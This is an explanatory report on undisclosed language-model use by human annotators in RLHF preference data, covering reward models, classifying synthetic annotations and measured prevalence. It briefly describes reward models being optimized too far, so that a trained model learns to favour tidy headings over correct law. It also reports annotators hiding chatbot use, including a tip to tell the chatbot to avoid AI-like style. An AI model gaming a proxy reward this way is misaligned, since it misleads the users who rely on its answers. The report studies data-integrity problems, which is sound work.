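# Language-model-written annotator reasoning in human preference data and its effect on the human reference

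## Human preference data and the written reasons attached to it

Human preference data records which of two or more AI answers people prefer. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to compare answers and then train their models on the results. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to problems whose goal is hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can say which of two answers is clearer or kinder.

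The annotators who do this work are crowd workers on a website or specialists whom a data company hires for their expertise. A preference label is an annotator's recorded choice between two answers, and it often includes a strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Many projects also ask for a justification, which is the annotator's written explanation of why one answer is better. A second person may check the work and write a comment on it, called a review note.

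Developers buy and use preference data and the written reasons attached to it as human judgment, but some annotators have a language model write the reasons, and some let it make the choice too. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several contractors who had lost their work on OpenAI projects for using AI. Contamination is undisclosed language-model content in data that a company collects and uses as human judgment. How much harm it does depends on what the choice and the written reason are each used for.

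### From a prompt to a reviewed comparison

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether a clause capping a seller's liability in a supply contract is enforceable, and gets two answers. Answer A has tidy headings, a numbered analysis and a firm conclusion, though its whole argument rests on a repealed statute. Answer B is plainer and a little long-winded but applies the law in force. A lawyer working as an annotator rates B much better and writes, "A relies on a repealed statute, so its conclusion has no basis." A reviewer confirms the repeal and adds a note approving the item. The lawyer's rating is the preference label, the written sentence is the justification, and the reviewer's comment is the review note.

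Projects use different scales to collect preferences. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a common five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that doesn't allow ties. In that early work, and in much that followed, developers reduced the ratings to a binary label before training, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The chosen answer isn't necessarily correct, since two answers to a legal question can both be wrong, and the label then records which is less wrong.

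Written reasons are sometimes optional and sometimes compulsory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, let participants add optional notes. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf, chose the one that handled private details better, and had to give a free-text reason for every choice. Commercial projects ask for reasons too. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily score ChatGPT's replies and, according to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, justify their choice in writing. Cox (2026) described the project from leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*.

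Developers often buy preference data from a vendor and never meet the annotators. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers the work in weekly batches. Lambert gives six weeks as a typical delivery period and about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract, and warns buyers to expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. He also calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he writes, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Developers also knowingly use labels from language models, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and machine labels behind the latest systems. This is not contamination, because the developer knows where the labels came from, but an outsider who finds machine-like patterns in a finished model cannot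 tell whether they came from these labels or from contaminated human data.

### How a choice becomes a score

The standard method comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much the contractors would like the answer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without any human labels.

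So the people drop out before the last stage, and what remains of their judgment is whatever the reward model has picked up. It learns from the labels by way of a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score $r$. The model then sets the probability that an annotator prefers B to A at

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

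The function $\sigma$ turns any difference between scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices which annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For a single comparison that means making this quantity, the Bradley-Terry loss, small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

In the contract case, the lawyer chose B. If the reward model starts out giving A and B equal scores, it assigns that choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. If B scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If A scores two points higher, perhaps because the reward model has learned to give headings high scores, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly pushes B's score up and A's down.

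Only the difference between the scores counts. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and for the same reason, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, people need not give consistent absolute ratings. The difference also has an exact meaning. Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators prefers B, and write $d$ for the gap $r_B - r_A$. The average loss is then $-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$. Its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero exactly when $\sigma(d) = p$, that is, when

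$$r_B - r_A = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fitted reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference. If four in five annotators choose B, the odds are four to one and the gap is log 4, about 1.39. A real reward model only approximates this, because most pairs appear just a few times in its training data and one set of weights has to fit them all.

The formula leaves out both the justification for a choice and the identity of whoever made it. The lawyer's sentence about the repeal has no place in it, and Tamber and colleagues note that reward models of this usual kind learn from the final preference without using the explanations behind it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states as a formal assumption that human annotators produce the labels and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that most work on reward models relies on this without saying so. The calculation doesn't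 check this assumption, because $p$ is the share of labels in the file, wherever they came from.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the language model. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update to the language model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes, the update resembles ordinary training on text except that each answer is weighted by its reward. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want and that training can optimize it too far. If a reward model gives headings more weight than current law, the language model will learn to do the same, including in legal answers that no lawyer ever sees. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly, a method called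 direct preference optimization, but the training still relies on the same labels.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, so no annotator has to choose between answers. Human labels matter most where no such program exists. The contract question is an example, because the repeal is a fact but someone has to think to check it.

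### Why projects ask for reasons

The simplest purpose of a justification is to slow the annotator down. Someone who must write why B is better has to find a difference between A and B, and clicking at random takes more effort. After internal practice runs and three small pilot studies with five annotators each, Tamber and colleagues added a minimum length for the written reason and a warning for annotators who contradicted themselves. This benefit comes entirely from writing the reason. Even an excellent justification from a language model may be useless for this purpose, because the annotator has skipped the comparison that writing requires.

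Reasons also make labels easier to review. A bare "B" is hard to dispute, but a reviewer can confirm or refute a claim such as "A relies on a repealed statute" in a few minutes. In the privacy study, a language model scored every explanation for specificity and flagged the weak ones. The researchers then manually checked annotators with many flags and, if they confirmed that the work was poor, removed everything that annotator had submitted. Reviewers' notes are useful in a similar way, because annotators can learn from them what to correct and the buyer can see that somebody checked the work. This only holds if a person did check it, which is presumably why the instructions that Cox obtained forbid both annotators and reviewers to use AI for their comments.

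Written reasons also help explain labels, which matters most when labels conflict. Suppose a second lawyer prefers A. If her justification praises the analysis of the repealed statute, she has made a mistake and the project should discard her label. If she writes that both answers reach the same practical result and A is quicker to read, the two lawyers disagree about what a good answer is, and discarding either label would hide that disagreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected human-written justifications to make their labels easier to interpret, and also used them to train a model that writes a comparison before giving a verdict.

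In that last use, the text itself becomes training material. A model that writes critiques can learn from human critiques, or it can read them when it judges. Tamber and colleagues showed a language model the annotators' labels and explanations for two earlier answers to a prompt, then had it judge new answers to the same prompt. They found its judgments more reliable than without the labels and explanations. This practice is uncommon for now. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, describes written feedback as a richer signal than a label, but harder to collect and not much used.

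In the invented case, suppose someone gives both legal answers to a language model and asks it to justify a choice. The model writes that A is clear and well organised, but it misses the repeal. The example assumes this omission. A current model with access to a legal database might well catch the repeal, and how often models overlook what experts notice would have to be measured. But the text here is fluent, on topic and accurate about A as far as it goes. A reviewer who checks for effort and specificity would probably accept it, and would have to look up the statute to find the omission.

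### The human reference

The human reference, or human quality anchor, is the set of human judgments that developers treat as the standard when they train or check reward models and AI judges. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate other models' answers. The same kind of annotator usually provides the judgments for both training and checking.

Human preference data serves first as the target of training. The reward model in the InstructGPT work was trained to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves, and they did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

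Developers also use human preferences to evaluate the trained model. For InstructGPT, the contractors who had produced its training data preferred the largest model's answers to those of GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. Since people who shaped a model may be biased towards it, the team ran a preliminary test with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Researchers also check reward models and AI judges against human judgments. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, uses expert judgments as the correct answers for long, free-form responses because no other ground truth exists. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats reward models and language models as additional annotators and compares their choices with those of people.

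A bad label has different effects in training and testing. Suppose the contract comparison enters the data with A as the preferred answer. In training, the label shifts the reward model's scores slightly towards A, and other labels may offset the shift. In a test set, the label is the answer key, so an AI judge that picks A for its headings is marked correct, while one that rejects A because it found the repeal is marked wrong.

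Even without contamination, the human reference is far from exact. In the privacy comparisons of Tamber and colleagues, two annotators who judged the same pair agreed on the better message 78.1 percent of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of them. That sample is small and the task depends a good deal on taste, but both figures come from preference annotation itself. Developers collect many labels so that individual errors offset one another. This works as long as the errors are independent, but annotators who consult the same language model may all make the same error.

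## When a human annotation counts as synthetic

An annotator can ask a language model about a spelling, a sentence or the verdict. How much this damages the data depends on who chose the label and whose reasons the text gives, because the buyer is paying for a person's choice and reasons. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, sample instructions from a company that supplies expert annotators, tell the annotator that the project's goal is to learn which responses people prefer, and why.

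An annotation is synthetic to the extent that the answer to either question is "a language model". A synthetic annotation is contamination if nobody told the people who use the data that it is synthetic. The table applies both questions to the invented contract case, in which answer A relies on a repealed statute and answer B applies current law.

| Who chose the label? | Whose reasons does the text state? | What the item contains | The lawyer's item |
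|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | The lawyer's | Human judgment throughout | She finds the repeal, rates B much better and writes that A relies on a repealed statute. |
| The lawyer | A model's | Human label, borrowed justification | She finds the repeal and rates B much better, then submits a model's paragraph praising B's careful treatment of liability. |
| A model | The lawyer's | Delegated judgment, human reasons | She passes on a model's choice of A, then skims A and writes that its numbered analysis is easy to follow. |
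| A model | A model's | Delegated judgment, borrowed justification | She pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice of A along with its praise of A's structure. |

The text is therefore a poor guide to whether the label is human. A model-written justification can accompany a sound choice, and a reviewer who discards the item because the prose is machine-written also discards the lawyer's discovery. The opposite error is harder to catch. If the lawyer passes on a model's choice but explains it in her own words, a reviewer who sees human-written text may take the label as human too.

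A reason here means a claim about the answers that supports the label, such as that the statute is no longer in force. The reason is the lawyer's if she reached it herself, regardless of who typed the final sentence. She can be wrong about the law or about her own motives. People often misjudge why they preferred something, and their mistaken explanations are still human data. A machine translation of her notes is therefore not a borrowed justification, because the model supplied only the wording.

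Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) drew a similar line in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 people to records of the paid studies those people had completed on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Their coding rules distinguish between a model supplying content that answers part of what the study wanted from the participant and a model editing, translating or expressing an answer whose substance the participant had already given. A language model applied the rules, and the lead author coded 100 submissions by hand as a check. The two agreed on whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 88 percent of those submissions, or 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Someone who can read the chat can therefore draw the line fairly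 reliably, but a company buying preference data normally sees only what the annotator submitted.

### From a spelling check to a delegated judgment

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes participants who use a model for parts of a task from those who hand over the whole task, and describes a continuum between them with "no clear cutoffs". This scale measures how much of the task is automated, which is different from how much human information is lost. A model that translates three pages of the lawyer's notes does far more work than one that replies "A", but it preserves far more of the lawyer's judgment.

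Spelling correction barely affects the content of an annotation. If the lawyer types that response A relies on a "repealled statue" and a program fixes both words, her choice, its strength and her reason stay the same.

An accurate translation preserves the annotator's label and her reason for it. Suppose she writes in Italian that a statute is *abrogata*, meaning that the legislature has repealed it. If the English version says "overturned", a reviewer will look for a court ruling that doesn't exist. The mistranslation changes her reason but not her label, and her original note could be used to correct it if she kept it.

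Polishing a text with a language model can change its meaning. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments. They then compared the models' edits with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and pushed different essays in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps".

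Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. This could matter more in a justification than in an essay. When a lawyer writes "I couldn't find this statute in the current code," she reports a search and shows her uncertainty. A polished version such as "The statute is no longer in force" overstates her confidence and omits how she checked.

Other work on argumentative writing has found similar results. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) observed that models tend to scatter their edits and change the meaning notably, while people make self-contained edits that preserve it. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, the rewrites were about 5 to 37 percent shorter on average, depending on the model. None of this evidence comes from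 preference annotation. Abdulhai and colleagues also used the lighter models of the three companies, and stronger ones may edit more faithfully. A one-sentence justification gives a model less room to change the meaning than an essay does, but if the edit loses the point, there is no other sentence to preserve it.

Counting changed words doesn't solve the problem, because a one-word edit can change the meaning. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a study of detecting AI-polished writing, sets either the degree of polishing or the exact number of words the model may edit, and instructs the model to keep the meaning the same. But replacing "repealed" with "outdated" changes only one of the twelve words in the lawyer's sentence, and it turns a legal fact that a reviewer can look up into a vague complaint.

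When an annotator makes a choice and then has a model write the justification, the label and its strength still come from the annotator, but the reason doesn't. A model asked why B is better will generate arguments for B, and whether or not they mention the repeal, they don't record what persuaded the lawyer. This does the most harm when annotators disagree. If a second lawyer wrongly chose A, a model's plausible defence of that choice could lead the project to record the error as a difference of opinion.

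When an annotator reads a model's opinion before choosing, it is unclear whether the label itself is still human. How much of the lawyer's own judgment it contains depends on what she already thought. If she had found the repeal and rejects the model's praise of A, her judgment is intact. If she had no view and the model gave her one, most of the label's content comes from the model, even though she chose in good faith. The finished item doesn't show which of these happened. The definition can't settle how far such advice moves people's labels, which is a question for experiments.

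When an annotator delegates a judgment to a model, the label contains almost no human judgment beyond a weak veto, since the annotator might have refused to submit an absurd choice. Adding annotators doesn't help if they all delegate to the same model. If five lawyers each get comparisons right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 94 percent of the time. If all five instead submit the choice of one model that is right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is also right 80 percent of the time.

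Participants can delegate to AI even when a task involves no writing. In the Prolific records of Sehgal and colleagues, 53 percent of the submissions with AI assistance included help with a choice, rating or other fixed-form answer, and 55 percent included help with a subjective response such as a preference or an evaluation. The records cover many kinds of research studies, perhaps few of them about AI answers, and the researchers could see what ChatGPT had replied but not whether the participant had submitted it.

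### Four hard cases

A non-native speaker might write exact notes and have a language model translate them into English. She writes that response A cites a repealed provision, names the repealing act, and adds that response B is right on the point. The English text makes the same claims, so her reasons are human and there is no contamination. If she had written only "B better, A wrong on law" and the model had returned three sentences of legal analysis, the model would have supplied the analysis. Sehgal and colleagues apply this rule by coding an answer as model-supplied when the participant provides a scaffold and the model materially adds to what the study set out to measure.

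An expert who heavily edits a model's draft is harder to classify, because the finished text mixes two sources. Suppose the lawyer has already chosen B. She asks for a draft justification, deletes half of it, rewrites the rest and adds a sentence about the repeal. Her label and the added sentence are human, and that sentence may be the only part of the text that the buyer couldn't have got from a chatbot. Any claims she kept from the draft came from the model, however thoroughly she reworded them. It makes sense to classify each claim separately and describe the whole as "mixed". Editors can also overlook what a draft omits, because they see only what it contains.

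When an expert reads a model's reasons and sincerely agrees, her agreement is evidence that she examined the argument and found no fault with it. The opinion is hers in the ordinary sense, as it would be if a colleague had persuaded her, and it may well be right. But the buyer wanted to know what she would have noticed by herself. Her agreement has some value, and a project could collect it deliberately, though selling it as an independent choice contaminates at least the justification. Whether the label is also contaminated depends on whether she had made up her mind before she read the argument. If she hadn't, it is unclear whether she or the model made the choice. It would be better to mark such an item as assisted than to put it in either row of the table.

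A review usually still counts as human if the reviewer uses a model only to find errors. Suppose he asks it for possible mistakes in the lawyer's justification, and it flags the date of the repeal. If he then checks the official record and writes his own note, he has established the fact himself. A separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues gives some support for treating this kind of use more leniently. They let 55 people use a model while writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 28 generated little or no text with it. Some of these 28 consulted it for information or advice, and others refused to use it at all. Their essays resembled those of people without access to a model, while the essays of heavy users formed a separate cluster. However, participants chose how to use the model, so the groups may have differed from the start, and writing an essay is different from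 reviewing an annotation. The reviewer's approval also covers only what he examined. If he checks only the model's suggestions, he will miss any error the model overlooks, and if he approves an item merely because the model found no mistakes, he has delegated the review to the model.

### Nearby cases that are not contamination

Openly synthetic feedback comes from a language model and is marked as such. Kovatchev (2025) annotated the same data for reinforcement learning from human feedback several times, using both human labellers and language models, to find out where disagreement comes from. This comparison required knowing which labels came from which source. Developers who train on openly synthetic feedback can weigh, limit or remove it because they can identify it.

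Sanctioned assistance is model use that a project allows or requires. Sehgal and colleagues recorded whether a study visibly encouraged AI use, visibly prohibited it or did neither, and they did not count the last case as permission. Anyone who receives the data also has to be told what use was permitted. If a vendor lets its annotators draft justifications with a chatbot and then sells the batch to a developer as human-written, the developer has contaminated data even though the annotators broke no rule.

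Careless answers given without a model may be worthless, but they are not synthetic. One contractor told Cox of either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output to sabotage the training. Random choices also distort the results differently from choices copied from a model. If four in five annotators would prefer B and a fifth of all annotators click at random instead, B's share falls from 80 to 74 percent. If that fifth passes on a model's choice of A, B's share falls to 64 percent. A saboteur who recognises the better answer and picks the other one has the same effect as a model that is wrong.

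Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, where a person answers without holding any opinion, to genuine preferences. In two preference datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, which can do more harm than random noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. These findings are direct evidence from preference data that a label can fail to express a preference even when a person chose it without a language model's help.

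"Contamination" here concerns whether a person or a language model made the judgment. In machine learning, the word can also mean test-set leakage, a separate problem in which test questions appear in a model's training data and the model scores well because it has already seen them. A test set can have both problems.

### Whether assisted writing is synthetic

Some companies ban AI use without distinguishing minor uses from major ones. The instructions that Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use AI, and explicitly include AI translation and Grammarly, which is best known for correcting grammar. Mercor told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, because it hires experts for their expertise and judgement. The lawyer who uses AI to translate her exact notes would break a rule like this, just as the one who delegates everything would.

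There are good reasons for such a rule. A reviewer who receives fluent English cannot tell whether a model translated the annotator's reasons or invented them. The annotator may not notice the difference either, because models can change meaning when correcting grammar. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* warns that participants often use AI without realising that it undermines the data. A flat ban also avoids arguments about how much polishing is too much. The concern predates the current disputes at OpenAI's contractors. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a large minority of crowd workers on a summarising task had used language models, and called for ways to "ensure that human data remain human".

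Yet two of these researchers, Veselovsky and Ribeiro, later warned against treating all language model use as cheating. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), they and their colleagues point out that assistance may improve some studies, ask whether text written with a spellchecker is synthetic, and expect the threshold for concern to shift as these tools become part of ordinary writing. Their experiments also showed a drawback of prohibiting language models. Workers summarised scientific abstracts, and the summaries that a classifier identified as machine-written kept 40 percent of the essential keywords, compared with 31 percent for the others. Directly asking workers not to use language models lowered keyword retention by 5.8 percent.

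A ban may therefore make the product worse if the buyer only wants a good summary. But the machine-written summaries were also more alike, which bears on a two-part test proposed in the same paper. The first part is whether the work aims to learn about human behaviour, preferences or opinions, and the second is whether the variety of human responses matters. According to the paper, harm is likely to be greatest when both are true. Preference annotation nearly always meets the first condition and often meets the second, so even the more permissive view, applied consistently, implies strict rules for most preference data. The exceptions are narrow factual questions, such as whether a statute is in force. A range of opinions is not useful there, and a lawyer with a good model may do better than one without.

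Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, frames the remaining disagreement by separating help that shapes a person's response from help with how it is expressed, and asks when AI should count as part of the normal conditions under which people respond. To answer that, researchers have to specify whose thinking they are studying. For preference data, that could be the lawyer alone or the lawyer with the tools she uses at work. A developer can legitimately buy either, but one who pays for the lawyer's unaided judgment and receives her tool-assisted judgment has contaminated data, even if that data is more accurate.

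A total ban on AI use is therefore defensible as a rule of conduct for annotators whose chats nobody can inspect, but it is a bad definition of synthetic data. It treats a faithful translation the same as a judgment delegated to AI, so the number of annotators a company dismisses for using AI is not a count of synthetic labels. A project could bring what it prohibits closer to what is synthetic by allowing translation if annotators also submit their original notes. Someone determined to cheat could fake the notes, but the lawyer writing in Italian would no longer have to choose between hiding the translation and leaving out what she knows.

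## How often annotators use language models

No known study measures how often annotators use language models to write justifications or choose preference labels. The best measured rates come from a related task in mid-2023, when crowd workers summarised medical abstracts and about a third of their summaries appeared to be machine-written. The evidence closest to preference annotation comes from annotators who spoke to journalists in 2026. They described the practice as common and explained why people do it, but their accounts are not enough to calculate a rate.

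### The summaries of 2023

Veselovsky and colleagues ran their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers condensed abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to about 100 words. They earned a dollar per summary, which the team estimated took four minutes. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers produced 46 usable summaries. In the instructions, the researchers asked for high quality and did not mention language models. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a model, so other crowd work of the time may well have had lower rates of language model use.

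To detect machine-written summaries, the team trained its own classifier on human summaries from an earlier run of the task and on 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier estimates the probability that a text is machine-written, and it was right on 99 percent of test texts. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 percent) a probability above 50 percent, but only 15 (33 percent) a probability above 98 percent.

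The widely quoted range of 33 to 46 percent comes from applying two cut-offs to the same texts. It doesn't reflect the sampling uncertainty, which is much larger because the sample is small. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 20 to 45 percent for the strict cut-off and from 31 to 61 percent for the loose one.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which they did not give to the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of language model use, because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract they were summarising. But in 13 of the pasted summaries, the longest passage shared with the abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so most of the pasted text probably came from somewhere else. The classifier labelled 10 of these 13 synthetic, even with the strict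 cut-off.

Four to six weeks later, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* gave the same kind of task to 161 workers on Prolific, again without any instruction about language models. One of its three estimates of the synthetic share counted every summary that was more than 50 percent likely to be synthetic, which gave 33.3 percent. This count treats a summary at 51 percent as certainly synthetic and one at 49 percent as certainly human, so a second estimate averaged the probabilities and gave 35.2 percent. The researchers calibrated the probabilities before averaging them, so that about 70 percent of the texts with a probability of 70 percent, for example, should be synthetic.

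An estimate of 35.4 percent came from correcting the simple count for the classifier's error rates. Suppose the classifier catches a share $t$ of machine-written texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones. If the true synthetic share is $\pi$, the share of texts it flags, $q$, will be

$$q = \pi t + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

With invented values of $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.02$, a flagged share of 33.3 percent implies a true share of about 35.6 percent. The correction raises the estimate here because the machine-written texts the classifier misses outnumber the human-written texts it wrongly flags.

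The similarity of the three results is weak evidence that they are right, because they all use the same classifier. If it misclassifies the prose of Prolific workers, all three will be wrong in the same direction. Records of copying and pasting provide a better check, because the classifier had no access to them. The classifier marked 55 percent of summaries as synthetic when the worker had copied and pasted text, and 9 percent otherwise.

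The 9 percent may include people who retyped a chatbot's answer from another window. If all of it is false alarms, and the classifier makes them at the same rate for everyone, the formula with $f = 0.09$ still gives a synthetic share of 27 percent. That figure assumes the classifier misses nothing, and any misses would raise it. So a rate of at least a quarter looks fairly secure for this task, on this platform, in the summer of 2023.

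In a later experiment with 720 workers, designed mainly to test ways of discouraging model use, the same team found that summaries classified as synthetic were more alike in content than the human ones. The synthetic summaries scored 45.6 percent on a measure of text similarity, against 27.1 percent for the human ones, and 91.4 against 87.4 on BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording. Part of this gap may come from the method, because a classifier that recognises machine prose by its recurring features will tend to put similar texts in the same group.

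The synthetic summaries also retained more keywords when the team identified model use from workers' own admissions or from strict signs such as an impossibly fast completion, so the result doesn't depend on the classifier. Nobody has tested whether justifications behave like summaries. If they do, a reviewer who reads them one at a time will see the better coverage but miss how similar they are, which only shows when many are read together.

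### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 figures are now out of date. *Prevalence and Prevention* predicted that its estimates would not hold for long, because the tools and people's habits in using them were changing together. It also found that workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were more likely to use it for the task, which suggests that rates rise as everyday use spreads. Newer studies cover more kinds of work, but they count different things.

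*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen what they believed was language model use in their data. This figure is weak evidence of how many workers use language models, because a researcher who noticed one suspicious answer among thousands counts the same as one who noticed hundreds.

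The respondents mostly relied on their own impressions. Among the 44, nearly two thirds mentioned an AI-like writing style and as many mentioned unusually fast completion, while only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported cases more often, at 60 percent. Velutharambath and colleagues take this as a sign that less experienced colleagues miss cases, though people with longer careers have also run more studies in which a case could occur. The survey's recruitment may also have inflated the figures, because researchers who worry about the problem had more reason to answer.

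More than half of these 100 researchers had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs, which is close to preference annotation, but the 44 percent isn't broken down by type of task. Nine respondents, out of either the 162 who completed the survey or the 155 whose answers the team kept, admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it. Nobody had told them not to use it, but the survey asked for their own experiences and opinions.

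Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. This is close to the 2023 estimates, but it is the share of people who admit to using a model, whether for every answer or for one in fifty. Such admissions are also unreliable. In the 720-worker experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers identified by strict signs as having used a model admitted it.

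Sehgal and colleagues, who matched donated ChatGPT histories to Prolific records, reached a very different conclusion. The title of their 2026 paper describes AI-assisted submissions as "rare and highly concentrated". The chats show what people asked for, so the method doesn't rely on guessing from style. But it can't detect the use of other chatbots, and people who have broken a study's rules have a reason not to donate their chats. The records also cover many kinds of study, including some in which a model saves little effort, so the rate could be low overall but high for summaries.

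The share of annotators who use a model can differ from the share of items they complete. If one annotator in ten uses a model and, by working faster, completes three times as many items as each of the others, model users supply a quarter of the items. The two shares were nearly the same in the Mechanical Turk study because almost every worker wrote a single summary, but commercial annotators may complete hundreds of comparisons. A developer training a reward model needs to know the share of labels affected, which a survey of annotators wouldn't provide even if everyone answered honestly.

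Researchers sometimes try to keep language-model use out of their own data without measuring how common it is among annotators. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, forbade AI use, flagged participants who selected and copied text, and excluded the flagged annotations. Even a published count of these flags would give only a rough rate of language-model use, because people also copy text for other reasons and can photograph the screen instead.

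Some model use in preference annotation is allowed. The guidelines for human annotators on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from preferences collected with both people and AI, covered the use of language models and web search. A future survey that asked annotators only whether they use a model at work would count these annotators together with those who hide their use. To measure contamination, it would also have to ask what the project allowed and whether the buyer knew.

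### Testimony from AI trainers

In June 2026, New Scientist published interviews with people who earn money by training AI systems. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in Artificial Intelligence) retells their accounts under the names Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice said that using chatbots for this work was very widespread. She said every company she had worked for had clear rules about it and visibly tried to catch offenders, but she doubted they could stop it. She felt no guilt and thought anyone could escape notice by telling the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

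Bob used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same. He reviewed screenshots that a monitoring tool took of workers' desktops at random moments. Some people had ChatGPT open in another tab, and others had folders whose names revealed that they were using AI. He said management's attitude varied between mild tolerance and an outright ban. English extracts from the article, reposted by a forum user called Infrapink, identify his employer as Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI.

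Outlier's workers produce preference data. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* quotes the platform's general instructions, under which a worker reads a conversation, compares two models' answers, decides which is better and justifies the choice. But Bob's account doesn't establish that the people he caught were doing this task. Carol used one language model to help create scenarios and another for the files that went with them, so she contaminated material for AI training and testing, but perhaps no preference labels.

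Cox's reporting in September 2026 was closer to preference annotation, since some contractors on OpenAI projects rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. He spoke to three contractors working on various OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. One told him that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that people constantly lose their work for it. Two of the three said that companies had dismissed people for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that it immediately removes an expert from a project once it confirms AI use. Its statement did not include the number of removals.

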